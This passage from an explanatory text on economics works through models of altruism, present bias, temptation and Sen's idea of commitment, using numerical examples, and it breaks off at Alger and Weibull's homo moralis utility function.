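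With the better pair of acts fixed, the utilities can be worked out step by step, starting from 1 each. If Ana and Ben love each other, neither utility ever rises, so both settle at a solution no higher than 1. But 3 each is also a solution for the same acts, and a coherent system has only one. If they hate each other, the utilities can rise and fall from step to step, but the curves plotting each one's utility against the other's must still cross twice, which again gives two solutions. For larger groups, Ray and Vohra fix some people's utilities and reason about the rest, which is why smaller groups have to be coherent as well.

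The prisoner's dilemma looks like a counterexample because we can write its payoffs in the required form, with Ana's payoff depending only on her own act and Ben's payoff. If she cooperates, she gets 3 when he gets 3, and 0 when he gets 5. If she defects, she gets 5 when he gets 0, and 1 when he gets 1. For either act, her payoff is lower when his is higher, as if she were spiteful.

But the formula also has to cover payoffs that Ben never gets in the game, and Ray and Vohra show that no formula without jumps is coherent. In the simplest one, Ana's utility when she cooperates is 7.5 minus 1.5 times Ben's. If both cooperate, the only solution is a utility of 3 each, but the weights multiply to 2.25, so the feedback between their utilities grows without limit. A formula that prevents this growth gives mutual cooperation a second solution, in which each has a utility of at most 1. Ray and Vohra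 find a coherent formula with jumps for a similar dilemma. The need for jumps fits the intuition that Ana suffers from what Ben does to her, not from his doing well.

When nobody wishes anyone else ill, the theorem implies the stronger result that a single set of utilities is best for everyone at once and every equilibrium achieves it. This doesn't apply to Romeo and Juliet's spaghetti, because they share one plate and what one eats limits what the other can eat.

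Ray and Vohra's conditions are stricter than necessary. In the two-person case with fixed weights, they require each weight to be below 1 in absolute value. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, require only that the product *ab* be below 1. Their result covers the mother and son with weights of 3 and 0.2. It also covers any pair in which one person loves the other and is hated in return, however strongly, because *ab* is then negative.

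For larger groups with smooth utility functions, Heifetz and colleagues require that feelings not reinforce each other. Whenever people misjudge how well everyone is faring, at least one person's resulting utility must not reinforce the mistake. They also assume less about what people know. Each person takes the others' utilities as given, and in equilibrium those utilities turn out as expected, so nobody has to work out how an act will affect friends of friends.

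Outcomes can also be inefficient when people share a fixed total. Suppose Romeo has 90 per cent of the spaghetti, and he and Juliet each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's welfare. Both would prefer him to have only two thirds. If he can make gifts, he will give Juliet the difference.

With three people, gifts may not be enough, as Kenneth Arrow found in 1981. Suppose Ana and Cleo each put a weight of 1/2 on Ben's utility and none on each other's. Each can give him something she values at 1 and he values at 1.5. She would lose 1 by giving and gain only 0.75 from his pleasure, so neither gives. If both gave, each would lose 1 and gain 1.5, leaving her 0.5 ahead. Because they both care about Ben, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The theorem doesn't apply because their gifts affect his utility directly.

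### The rotten kid theorem

When family members bargain over shared resources, concern for each other narrows the range of Pareto optimal agreements. If two selfish spouses divide a sum of money, every division that uses all of it is Pareto optimal. *Family Bargaining with Altruism* (Pollak, 2022) shows that if they care about each other, only the divisions between her favourite and his are Pareto optimal. If Romeo and Juliet each put a weight of 1/2 on the other's utility, each would get between one third and two thirds of the plate.

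Pollak thinks altruism explains why wives in nineteenth-century England and America, who had few legal rights, did better than models of selfish bargaining predict. Social pressure on husbands might have had the same effect.

In 1974, the economist Gary Becker used a model without bargaining to argue that one generous parent can make a selfish child act in the family's interest. Suppose the parent has 80, the child has 20, and the parent always splits the family's income equally. She gives the child 30, so each has 50.

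The child can now do something that costs him 2 and brings her 5. He would have 18 and she would have 85, so she would give him 33.5 and each would end up with 51.5. That is 1.5 more than he would have otherwise, so he does it, although he cares nothing for her. He also won't do anything that brings him 2 and costs her 5, because he would end up with 1.5 less. This result is called the rotten kid theorem. Collins's *Rotten kids and altruism* describes a version in which the child would like to harm his siblings. The parent would make up a sibling's loss partly out of his share, so harming them would cost him money.

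The split need not be equal, as long as the child gets more when the family's total grows. But the parent must act last, and she must be giving him something. If she had 20 and he had 80, she would give him nothing, and he would never recover the 2 he spent on her. Becker also assumed that no one can make threats or binding promises, so the child can't hold out for more before he helps.

Bergstrom showed in 1989 that the theorem also depends on what money can compensate for. Suppose the act still brings the family 5, but requires effort that is as bad for the child as losing 3. If the effort doesn't change how much he would enjoy another dollar, a parent who compares how much each of them would benefit from the next dollar will still split the money equally. He would get 52.5, which is worth only 49.5 to him after the effort, less than the 50 he gets by refusing, so he refuses. If she gave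 him 54 and kept 51, both would be better off by 1. She might promise to do so, but he knows that once he had done the work, she would prefer an equal split.

Bergstrom's condition is that each person's private utility has the form

*u* = *A* × money + *B*

where *A* and *B* can depend on what everyone does, but *A* is the same for everybody. Moving a dollar from parent to child then lowers her private utility by exactly as much as it raises his. The family has a single total of utility to share out, and if each person's share grows with the total, everyone wants it to be as large as possible. In the example, the child's utility would be his money minus 3 if he did the work. A parent who wanted both of them to have the same utility would give him 54, and he would do it.

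### The Samaritan's dilemma

A parent's generosity can also encourage waste, because people who expect help have less reason to avoid needing it. James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975.

Suppose the child has 60 to last him two years. The parent will have 100 in the second year and will then split their combined money equally. The child's private utility in each year is the logarithm of what he spends. Without her help, he would spend 30 a year. With it, he gets 50 in the second year if he saves nothing, and only 52.5 if he saves 5. He therefore spends all 60 in the first year.

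Both could do better. If she gave him 50 regardless and he saved 5, he could spend 55 in each year, which he prefers to spending 60 and then 50, at no extra cost to her. But once he had saved the 5, she would want to cut her gift to 47.5, and because he foresees this, he saves nothing.

The parent behaves just as she does in the rotten kid theorem, but here she can't share the child's loss. When he gave up 2 to bring her 5, she in effect repaid half of his loss and let him keep half of her gain. When he saves, her generosity works like a 50 per cent tax, because she takes half of what he saved but can't make up for any of the pleasure he went without a year earlier. She could avoid the problem by committing to a fixed gift in advance, if she could bear to keep to it after he had spent everything.

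All of these results assume a certain amount of concern and work out what follows, so they aren't evidence that anyone has that concern. Good behaviour often isn't evidence of it either. The rotten child helps his mother just as a loving child would, so someone who saw only his actions couldn't tell which he was. Ana may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because she puts a weight above 2/3 on Ben's payoff, because she expects to meet him again, or because she follows the Kantian rule of doing what she would want everyone to do.

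Pollak cites a 2004 laboratory experiment in which parents and children cooperated more than strangers did, but less than the rotten kid theorem predicts. Perhaps the parents cared less about their children than Becker assumed, or the children didn't expect them to share the money afterwards.

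## Conflict between present and future selves

The parent in the Samaritan's dilemma would like to fix her gift in advance because she knows she will later want to change it. People have the same trouble with plans that concern only themselves. Ana may have a complete and transitive ranking of her options on Monday, and another a week later that orders the same options differently.

Such reversals can come from the way she discounts the future. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a payoff today has its full weight, and a payoff *k* days ahead has a weight of β × δᵏ. If u₀ is today's private utility, u₁ tomorrow's and so on, her total utility today is:

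U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary impatience and applies again for each further day. The factor β applies once, to everything after today, and a person whose β is below 1 has what economists call present bias. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to describe how one generation treats later ones, and it became a common model of individuals after David Laibson's work in 1997.

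Suppose that β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

| Choice | Value of the 10 today | Value of the 15 today |
|---|---|---|
| 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10 in seven days or 15 in eight | 5 | 7.5 |

Ana prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow, but she also prefers 15 in eight days to 10 in seven, so she plans to wait for the 15. When the seventh day comes, the choice is again between 10 today and 15 tomorrow, and she takes the 10. She has learned nothing in the meantime and still uses the same formula for discounting delayed rewards. A utility function can represent her preferences on each day, but no single function can represent them on both days.

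A trader could exploit this reversal even though the person's preferences never form a cycle. If she holds a claim to 10 on day 7, she will pay 1 today to swap it for 15 on day 8. On day 7, she will pay another 1 to swap back. If she foresaw the second trade, she would refuse the first.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which ways of discounting avoid such reversals. He separated two reasons for giving a date special weight. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because that day is his birthday or because it is soon. The birthday matters equally whether it is near or far off, so it causes no conflict. Giving weight to how soon the day is can cause conflict, because the weight changes as the day approaches.

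Today, the choice between a payoff on day 7 and one on day 8 depends on how much less weight a payoff gets when it is eight days away than when it is seven days away. On day 7, the choice depends on how much less weight a payoff gets when it is one day away than when it is immediate. For the two choices always to agree, each extra day of delay must reduce the weight by the same proportion, so the weight at *k* days is δᵏ. This is exponential discounting, which Strotz called the "harmony case". It allows extreme impatience. With a δ of 0.5 and no β, Ana would take 10 over 15 both today and next week, and she would never go back on a plan.

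### Foreseeing the change

A person who doesn't notice the conflict keeps making plans and dropping them. Strotz called such people spendthrifts. Someone who does notice can restrict her later choices or plan around them.

Binding oneself means removing a future option or attaching a penalty to it. Ana would give up as much as 2.5 today to make sure she waits for the 15, because she currently values waiting at 7.5 and the alternative at 5. Strotz's examples include Christmas clubs, which were savings plans that people joined despite poor interest, and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he "could use the interest". He thought people would bind themselves more often if uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities didn't give them a reason to keep options open.

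If Ana can't bind herself, she can still choose the best plan among those she will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning. It requires the same backward reasoning that the coffee drinker needed when she knew the trader's offers in advance.

Foresight doesn't always help. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) compared how "naive" people, who don't expect their preferences to change, and "sophisticated" people, who do, choose when to do something they must do exactly once. Suppose Ana has to file a tax return on one of four days, and filing gets more unpleasant the longer she waits. She also has a bottle of wine to drink on one of the four days, and the wine gets better with time. For simplicity, the same numbers measure the unpleasantness of filing and the pleasure of the wine, and β is again 0.5 and δ is 1.

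| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of filing, or pleasure of drinking | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

If Ana is naive, she puts off the tax return on day 1 because tomorrow's cost of 6 seems like only 3. She puts it off again on days 2 and 3 for the same reason, and files on day 4 at a cost of 14.

If she is sophisticated, she knows that on day 3 she would rather wait, since 9 is more than half of 14. Waiting on day 2 would therefore mean filing on day 4. On day 2 that seems to cost 7, so she will file then at a cost of 6. Knowing this on day 1, she waits until day 2.

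With the wine, foresight makes things worse. A naive Ana plans to wait for day 4 but drinks the wine on day 3, when 9 at once beats half of 14. A sophisticated Ana knows that she would give in on day 3. On day 2 she would be waiting only for that 9, which counts as 4.5, so she would drink the wine then for 6. On day 1 she would be waiting only for that 6, which counts as 3, so she drinks the wine immediately and gets 4.

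Rabin and O'Donoghue found that even a small present bias can do severe harm. When the cost is immediate, it can severely harm only naive people, whose short delays add up. When the reward is immediate, it can severely harm only sophisticated people, who see no point in waiting for something they know they won't wait long enough to get.

The two types often act alike. In an example from Collins's *Sophisticated present bias*, both take $100 after one week instead of $110 after two, but the naive person had expected to wait. An observer who saw only the final choice couldn't tell them apart. Willingness to pay for a binding arrangement is better evidence, because a person who expects to keep to her plan has no reason to buy one.

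### One ranking of menus

People also avoid temptations they would resist. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning, but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. She might choose a vegetarian restaurant so that hamburgers aren't on the menu. At a restaurant that serves both, she might still order the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger would take some effort.

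Their model represents her preferences over menus, not just over meals. It uses two utility functions. The commitment utility *u* ranks meals when each is the only one available, and the temptation utility *v* measures how strongly each one tempts her. The value of a menu is:

U(menu) = highest *u* + *v* on the menu − highest *v* on the menu

She chooses the meal with the highest *u* + *v*. If that is also the most tempting meal, the two *v* terms cancel and only its *u* remains. Otherwise, self-control lowers her utility by the difference in temptation between the most tempting meal and the one she eats.

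Suppose the vegetarian dish has a commitment utility of 5 and doesn't tempt her at all, and the hamburger has a commitment utility of 2.

| Menu | Value if the hamburger's temptation is 2 | Value if it is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 5 | 5 |
| Hamburger only | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

If the temptation is 2, she orders the vegetarian dish from the full menu, since 5 is more than 2 + 2. But resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 2. If the temptation is 4, she orders the hamburger. Either way, she is better off if the restaurant doesn't serve hamburgers. An agent who cared only about what she ate would never gain from losing an option she wasn't going to choose.

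Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus has this form exactly when it meets four conditions. Three are familiar conditions applied to menus of lotteries: the ranking must be complete and transitive, it must be continuous, and it must satisfy independence. The fourth, set betweenness, is new. It requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B.

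The formula also gives a new answer for an agent who has both a utility function and its opposite. If *v* is −*u*, then *u* + *v* is 0 for every option, so she is indifferent when she chooses from a menu. But beforehand, she values the menu at the *u* of its worst item. If Ana's *u* is the number of guests and her temptation to be alone is exactly as strong, she doesn't mind on the night whether twenty people come or none, yet a week earlier she would pay to rule out an empty house.

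Ana's reversal over the 10 and the 15 fits the model too. Let *u* be the amount of money, and suppose temptation adds 10 to the score of the 10 when she can have it at once. At a distance neither payment tempts her, so she prefers the 15. On the day, the 10 scores 20 and the 15 scores 15, so she takes the 10. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) reports that in finite settings the model can generate all the behaviour that models of changing preferences can, as well as self-control.

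They say that the agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunch. In the example with a temptation of 4, resisting the hamburger would leave her with 5 − 4 = 1, and giving in would leave her with 2. So in the morning she already thinks it will be better to have the hamburger if both meals are on the menu. Her morning and lunchtime selves agree about every combination of menu and meal.

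This describes some people well, but others leave for lunch hoping to order the vegetarian dish whatever else is on offer, and then fail to do so. Their morning and lunchtime preferences do conflict. Yet both kinds of person may choose the same restaurant to avoid the hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that when nobody ever resists temptation, their model implies the same behaviour as Strotz's. In a footnote, they compare their method to Machina's observation that one can "resolve" a similar inconsistency by defining preferences over a large enough set of objects.

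As with the coffee drinker, the question is whether it is reasonable to describe the options more finely. "The vegetarian dish, after resisting a hamburger" does seem to be a worse lunch than "the vegetarian dish", because resisting takes effort. So for people who resist, the model seems to remove the contradiction. It also predicts that they would pay to get the hamburger off the menu, whereas a planner in Strotz's model who knew she would order the vegetarian dish from either menu wouldn't. For people who always give in, the model mostly just moves the conflict. It replaces separate rankings for the morning and lunchtime with two functions in one formula, which changes only the interpretation.

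Set betweenness also limits the kinds of temptation the model can represent. If resisting a hamburger and a cake together is harder than resisting either alone, then a menu with a vegetarian dish and both temptations is worse than a menu with the dish and just one of them. But the larger menu combines the two smaller ones, so under set betweenness it can't be worse than both. Gul and Pesendorfer mention such cases and exclude them to keep the model close to the standard one. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the condition rules out too much.

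### Caring about every later self

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". He compared a person making plans to a family of brothers who each care about all the others. The oldest divides an estate's yearly income, and every year the oldest dies and the next takes over. A brother who knows that later brothers will favour his favourites less may give them more now, or tie up the estate in a trust.

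If a person's successive selves are like relatives, the total utility of one might depend on that of another. Galperti and Strulovici (2017) show in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* that this dependence alone can produce present bias. In their model, each generation cares about its own consumption and the total utility of every later generation, which it works out by assuming that later generations will share its preferences. They note that the model applies equally to one person's successive selves.

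In the simplest case, today's self adds to her private utility the total utility of each later self, with a weight of αγᵏ for the self *k* days ahead:

U₀ = u₀ + α(γU₁ + γ²U₂ + γ³U₃ + …)

Call the sum in brackets S₀, and call the corresponding sum for tomorrow's self S₁, so that U₀ = u₀ + αS₀ and U₁ = u₁ + αS₁. Everything in S₀ after its first term is γ times S₁. Therefore:

S₀ = γ(U₁ + S₁) = γu₁ + (1 + α)γS₁

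Now write δ for (1 + α)γ. The same step turns S₁ into γu₂ + δS₂, then S₂ into γu₃ + δS₃, and so on. If δ is below 1 and private utilities stay within fixed limits, what remains shrinks to nothing:

S₀ = γ(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

Today's total utility is u₀ + αS₀, so tomorrow's private utility has weight αγ, and each later day's weight is δ times the previous day's. Since αγ = δ × α/(1 + α), this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = α/(1 + α), which is below 1 however large α is.

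If α is 1 and γ is 0.45, then β is 0.5 and δ is 0.9. Today's self can care about a later day directly or through the selves in between, who also care about it.

| Days ahead | Number of routes | Weight of each route | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2025 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0911 | 0.3645 |

Each extra day multiplies the weight of a route by 0.45. After tomorrow, each extra day also doubles the number of routes, so the total weight falls by only 10 per cent a day. The number of routes does not double between today and tomorrow, so the total falls by 55 per cent.

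Galperti and Strulovici use a grandmother, her son and his daughter to explain the resulting disagreement. Suppose they have the weights in the table, and the son could give up 2 units of private utility so that his daughter gains 3. His total utility would change by −2 + 0.45 × 3 = −0.65, so he refuses. The grandmother's would change by −0.45 × 2 + 0.405 × 3 = 0.315, so she wishes he would do it. But she would refuse to make the same sacrifice for him, because her total utility would then change by −0.65.

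There is no disagreement if each self cares only about the next one's total utility:

U₀ = u₀ + δU₁

Replacing U₁ with u₁ + δU₂, and continuing in the same way, gives u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …, which is exponential discounting. Each later day now counts by only one route, through each day before it, and each step reduces its weight by the same proportion. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Welfare Foundations of Discounting*, had already shown that exponential discounting amounts to caring directly about only the next of one's future selves.

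These results hold even when utilities aren't simply added together. Galperti and Strulovici prove that present bias follows whenever a generation's total utility rises with that of every later generation. They also prove that generations with the same preferences of this general kind can always agree about plans only if each cares directly about the next generation and no other. Phelps and Pollak had treated exponential discounting as perfect altruism and a β below 1 as imperfect altruism. Galperti and Strulovici's account reverses this, since the exponential discounter cares about her grandchildren only because her children do.

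In an earlier draft, *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Strulovici and Galperti (2013) drew a stronger conclusion about individuals. They argued that anyone who looks ahead in a logically consistent way takes account of their overall well-being in all future periods, and that anyone who does this will be inconsistent over time. The second claim follows from the mathematics, but the first is more doubtful. On Tuesday, such a person counts Thursday's dinner once for its own sake and again because their Wednesday self cares about it, so Bell and Keeney's complaint about counting one enjoyment several times applies. Someone who would rather count each dinner once, with exponential weights, doesn't seem to be making a logical mistake.

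The derivation also works backwards. Given any β and δ below 1, we can set α to β/(1 − β) and γ to δ(1 − β) and describe the person as caring about all her later selves. *Discounting and Future Selves* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 2002) points out that when β is exactly 0.5, the weights on later total utilities are exponential. So Ana may take 10 today over 15 tomorrow because she gives steady, direct attention to every later self, or because she simply likes money now. We can't tell which by measuring her present bias, because her choices would be the same in both cases.

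Adding concern for earlier selves changes the weights that today's self puts on later days. In a three-day example, each self puts a weight of 0.5 on the next self's total utility and 0.25 on that of the self after. If no self cares about earlier ones, today's self weights the private utilities of the next two days at 0.5 and 0.5 of her own. If each self also puts 0.4 on the total utility of the previous self and 0.16 on that of the one before, Galperti and Strulovici's solution for three generations gives weights of 0.75 and 0.625. The later selves' concern for today's self scales up everything she values by the same factor, as Ben's concern for Ana did, so it doesn't change the relative weights. Their concern for one another increases the weight on their own private utilities but not on today's. Galperti and Strulovici find the result counterintuitive, since one would expect today's utility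 to matter more when later selves care about it too.

A self who cares only about how later selves fare still has to predict what they will do. *Dynastic preferences, recursive utility and time consistency* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2023) therefore treats generations as players in a game, where each decides how much to consume and how much to leave, given how later generations will respond. An equilibrium of this game is a consistent plan in Strotz's sense. The paper proves that such equilibria exist for a wide range of altruistic preferences, provided that chance affects how much each generation inherits.

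Direct concern for later generations would be easier to detect if it weren't proportional to their total utility. Suppose that an extra unit of a descendant's total utility matters more to the grandmother when that descendant is badly off. If she learns that her great-grandchildren will be poor, she knows that her son is worse off too, because he cares about them, so she becomes more willing to give up consumption for him. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the same news would not change how she trades her own consumption against her son's.

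## Whether a utility function can describe acting from duty

In the models so far, people make sacrifices for others because the others' good raises their own total utility. People also make sacrifices because they promised to or think they ought to, and some of them don't expect to feel better afterwards. In "Rational Fools", Sen argued that economic theory had no good way to describe such people.

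### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguishes two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, that is sympathy, because what happens to other people affects your own welfare. If hearing about it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. You act on commitment when you choose an act that you believe is worse for you than an available alternative.

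Suppose Ana's welfare is her private utility plus half of Ben's. Sympathy alone can then explain why she would give up 2 units so that he gains 5, as in the earlier example. If Ben would gain only 3, giving would lower her welfare by 0.5. If she gives anyway because she promised to, she is acting on commitment.

Sen counts keeping a promise as commitment even when it is good for the person, provided she would have kept the promise had it been bad for her. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that a choice counts as commitment because of the person's reason for making it, not because of the effect she expects it to have on her welfare.

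Sen called acts based on sympathy "egoistic" in an important sense, because a sympathetic person takes pleasure in other people's pleasure. Peacock points out that Ana can expect to feel better after helping Ben without helping him *in order* to feel better. Sympathy also need not lead to action. If Cleo pays off Ben's debts, Ana can be glad without having done anything. But if she is glad only because she wrongly believes that someone has paid them, Peacock says this isn't sympathy in Sen's sense, which connects her welfare to Ben's actual welfare. (The coupled equations make the same connection, so they don't cover her mistake either.)

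Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B takes the large apple. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which one A would have taken. A says the smaller one, of course. B replies that A has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got.

B would be right if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because each boy would have ended up with the same apple either way, and A would have been just as pleased for B. Since A is angry, Sen infers that he would probably have chosen the small apple out of commitment, as a sacrifice he was prepared to make.

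The example isn't conclusive. A might sympathise with a polite friend but not with one who grabs the bigger apple. Or he might be angry because B broke a rule he expected them both to follow. Peacock discusses an interpretation in which A follows a norm, and also Geoffrey Brennan's doubts that the example shows commitment at all.

Economists often infer what is good for people from what they choose, and commitment undermines this inference. When Ana keeps her costly promise, an economist who equates choice with welfare will conclude that she is better off, although she has lost 0.5. Sympathy doesn't cause this problem, because Ana's welfare already includes her concern for Ben.

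Sen thought commitment was important in voting, in paying for public goods and at work, where employers can't rely on rewards and supervision alone. Commitment need not be admirable. Cudd notes in *Commitment as Motivation* that people also make sacrifices out of loyalty to a group whose cause may be bad.

### Ranking one's own rankings

Sen proposed using several rankings to describe a person. One reflects her own interests without sympathy, another her welfare with sympathy included, and a third her actual choices. Suppose Ana gives up 2 units so that Ben gains 3. In the first two rankings, her gift is worse than keeping the 2 units, and in the third it is better. Sen thought that someone who used a single ranking for all these purposes would be "a bit of a fool", which explains his title.

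A person can also rank preference rankings. Someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more would prefer a different ranking of meals to the one she has. A moral code can likewise order rankings from most to least moral, so that a change in someone's ranking can count as an improvement even if she still falls short of the ideal.

Sen applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben are selfish and play the earlier game. A moral code might place their selfish rankings below one that favours cooperating whatever the other player does. If both act as if they had the more moral ranking, each gets 3 instead of 1, which is better even by their selfish rankings. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, says Sen stressed that people do better this way by their "true" preferences. An observer who derived utility functions from Ana and Ben's choices would find the rankings they act on, not the selfish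 ones they have.

A ranking of rankings alone doesn't predict what anyone will do. The person who wishes she liked vegetarian food may still order a hamburger. To predict her choice, we also need to know which ranking she will follow on each occasion, as in the earlier models of choice by several orderings.

### The reply that people always do what they prefer

An obvious reply to Sen is that if Ana keeps her promise, she must prefer to keep it. A utility function can then represent her choice by assigning a higher number to keeping the promise than to breaking it. But if her choice is also the only evidence that keeping the promise was better for her, this is definitional egoism again, and we can no longer infer anything about her welfare from her preferences.

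The reply also doesn't let an observer predict her other choices. An observer who attributes Ana's gift to sympathy will infer that she puts a weight of more than 2/3 on Ben's private utility, since she gave up 2 so that he could gain 3. The observer will then predict that she would make the same gift next week, when she hasn't promised anything, but she won't if her weight is only 0.5.

A function that includes the promise does better. Suppose breaking it lowers Ana's total utility by 1 unit. Keeping it scores −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 and breaking it scores −1, so she keeps it. Without a promise, refusing scores 0, so she refuses.

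But this allows other considerations to outweigh a duty. If Ben would gain only 1 from the gift, Ana would break her promise, because keeping it would score −1.5. Some duties do seem to work this way. Someone who thinks a duty has absolute priority could rank every option in which she fulfils it above every option in which she doesn't. This ranking is consistent, but it violates continuity when applied to lotteries, because she would have to refuse any risk of failing in her duty, however small.

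People who take promises seriously still accept small risks of breaking them. Suppose Ana goes out for a coffee before an appointment she has promised to keep. The coffee is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and there is a one in ten thousand chance that getting it will make her miss the appointment. If she maximises expected utility, missing the appointment can't lower her utility by more than 10,000 units, so she should also be willing to miss it deliberately for any reward worth more than that. If she isn't, her utility function must assign different utilities to breaking a promise deliberately and failing to keep it by accident. That seems reasonable, but again we have to make a judgement about duty before we can define the utility function.

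Daniel Hausman defends a more careful version of the reply. He uses "preference" in the all-things-considered sense, so Ana's ranking already takes her duties into account, and she isn't choosing against it when she keeps her promise. He wants the word to have only this meaning, because calling both her welfare ranking and her overall ranking "preferences" invites confusion.

Hausman denies that preferences in this sense measure welfare, so his version doesn't defend egoism. He and Sen therefore agree that Ana can choose what is worse for her, but they disagree about whether one overall ranking describes her well. Sen objects that the ranking doesn't show whether she gives because she wants to help or because she feels bound to.

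Economists could try to keep the connection with welfare by adding the satisfaction Ana gets from keeping her promise. Osmani writes in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* that Sen considers this inadequate, because people often value their commitments beyond any satisfaction they get from them. Ana may feel satisfied because she did what she thought was right, in which case her satisfaction doesn't explain why she thought it was right.

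### Acting on someone else's goals

In later work, Sen separated three assumptions that economists make about self-interest.

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-centred welfare | Ana's welfare depends only on her own consumption and circumstances |
| Self-welfare goal | Ana's only goal is her own welfare |
| Self-goal choice | Ana's choices serve only her own goals |

Sympathy conflicts with self-centred welfare. If keeping her word is one of Ana's goals, she violates the self-welfare goal assumption, but her choices still serve her own goals. The controversial claim is that people can also violate self-goal choice.

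The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2005 that people can't act on goals they don't have. He reasoned that to act deliberately is to pursue a goal in light of one's beliefs. If Ana helps Ben get what he wants, then helping him is one of her goals. Pettit accepts that other people's goals can modify our own but denies that they can displace them.

Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can have good reason to follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he gives the example of a passenger enjoying the sunshine in a window seat, who is asked to lower the blind by a neighbour who wants to see his computer game. The passenger thinks the game is a silly waste of the neighbour's time, but he lowers the blind because he thinks it isn't his place to stop the neighbour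 from playing. He hasn't adopted the goal of helping the neighbour play, and he doesn't think that playing is good for the neighbour.

Pettit could reply that the passenger's goal is to respect other people's reasonable requests. It is hard to imagine behaviour that would refute this, because we can say that anyone who follows a rule has the goal of following it. The dispute seems to be more about whether following a rule counts as having a goal than about what the passenger will do.

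Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma, because acting on a commitment that comes from outside the agent doesn't express her agency, but a commitment that comes from inside doesn't displace her goals. Cudd answers that some commitments are tacit and regulate behaviour without becoming conscious or explicit. Someone who waits for others to leave a lift before getting in may never have formed a goal of doing so, though the habit is still hers.

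If a rule always forbids the same acts, a utility function can represent the choices of someone who follows it. The function ranks every permitted act above every forbidden one and orders the acts within each group by her other preferences. It represents her choices whether or not she considers the rule a goal, so it doesn't settle this dispute. This method fails when what the rule forbids depends on which other acts are available.

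### The polite guest

The guest in the earlier cake example takes the second-largest slice so as not to look greedy. Offered three slices, she takes the middle one. If the host removes the largest before she chooses, the middle slice becomes the largest, so she takes the smallest. No fixed ranking of slices fits both choices, because the middle slice would have to rank both above and below the smallest.

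Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses x when y is available must not choose y on another occasion when x is available. In Sen's own example, as Osmani describes it, a guest leaves the last apple on the table but would take one if there were several. Sen thinks such a guest is still maximising. She has a clear ordering of the options on each menu, but the ordering changes with the menu.

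A single ranking does fit the guest's choices if it ranks each slice together with the plate it comes from. Suppose the slices give her utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and taking the largest slice on a plate lowers her utility by 2.5.

| Plate | Large slice | Middle slice | Small slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three slices | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle and small only | | −0.5 | 1 |

She takes the slice with the highest score each time. "The middle slice when there was a larger one" and "the middle slice when there wasn't" count as different outcomes under Broome's test, because she has a sensible reason to prefer one to the other.

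Without such a test, redescription would also let a utility function fit any choices the guest makes here. If each option's description includes the menu, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to the slice the guest takes from each plate and 0 to the others. Three slices make four possible plates with at least two slices, and there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to choose one slice from each plate. Unlimited redescription allows all 24, while fixed rankings without ties allow only 6. With four slices, fixed rankings allow only 24 of 20,736 patterns.

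A definite rule about manners can be more restrictive than the standard theory. Suppose we know that the slices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the guest, and the only unknown is how much utility she loses by taking the largest one on offer. Apart from ties, three patterns are possible. If the loss is below 1, she always takes the largest slice. If it is above 2, she never does. If it is between 1 and 2, she takes the largest only when the choice is between the large slice and the small one. So redescribing the options need not reduce the theory's testable content, as long as the observer specifies in advance which features of the menu matter and how.

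The motive can suggest further tests. Cudd discusses an example of Sen's in which people take turns picking fruit from a basket with only one mango left. If Ana takes the mango, she deprives someone else of it when she picks second to last, but not when she picks last. If she leaves it only when she picks second to last, she is probably thinking of the person after her. If she leaves it in both cases, she may be worried about looking greedy, and we could see whether she takes it when nobody is watching.

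Sometimes two options lead to the same result in different ways. In another of Sen's examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but won't rush over to take it. Sen calls sitting in the chair a "culmination outcome". A "comprehensive outcome" also includes how she came to sit there. The boy with the small apple also seems to care about comprehensive outcomes. He can prefer taking the small apple himself to having B leave it for him, though he eats the same apple either way.

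### Doing what everyone should do

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, give a utility function for one kind of duty, the duty to act as one would want everyone to act. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff to someone who does x when the other person does y. The utility of a person they call *homo moralis* is:

U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

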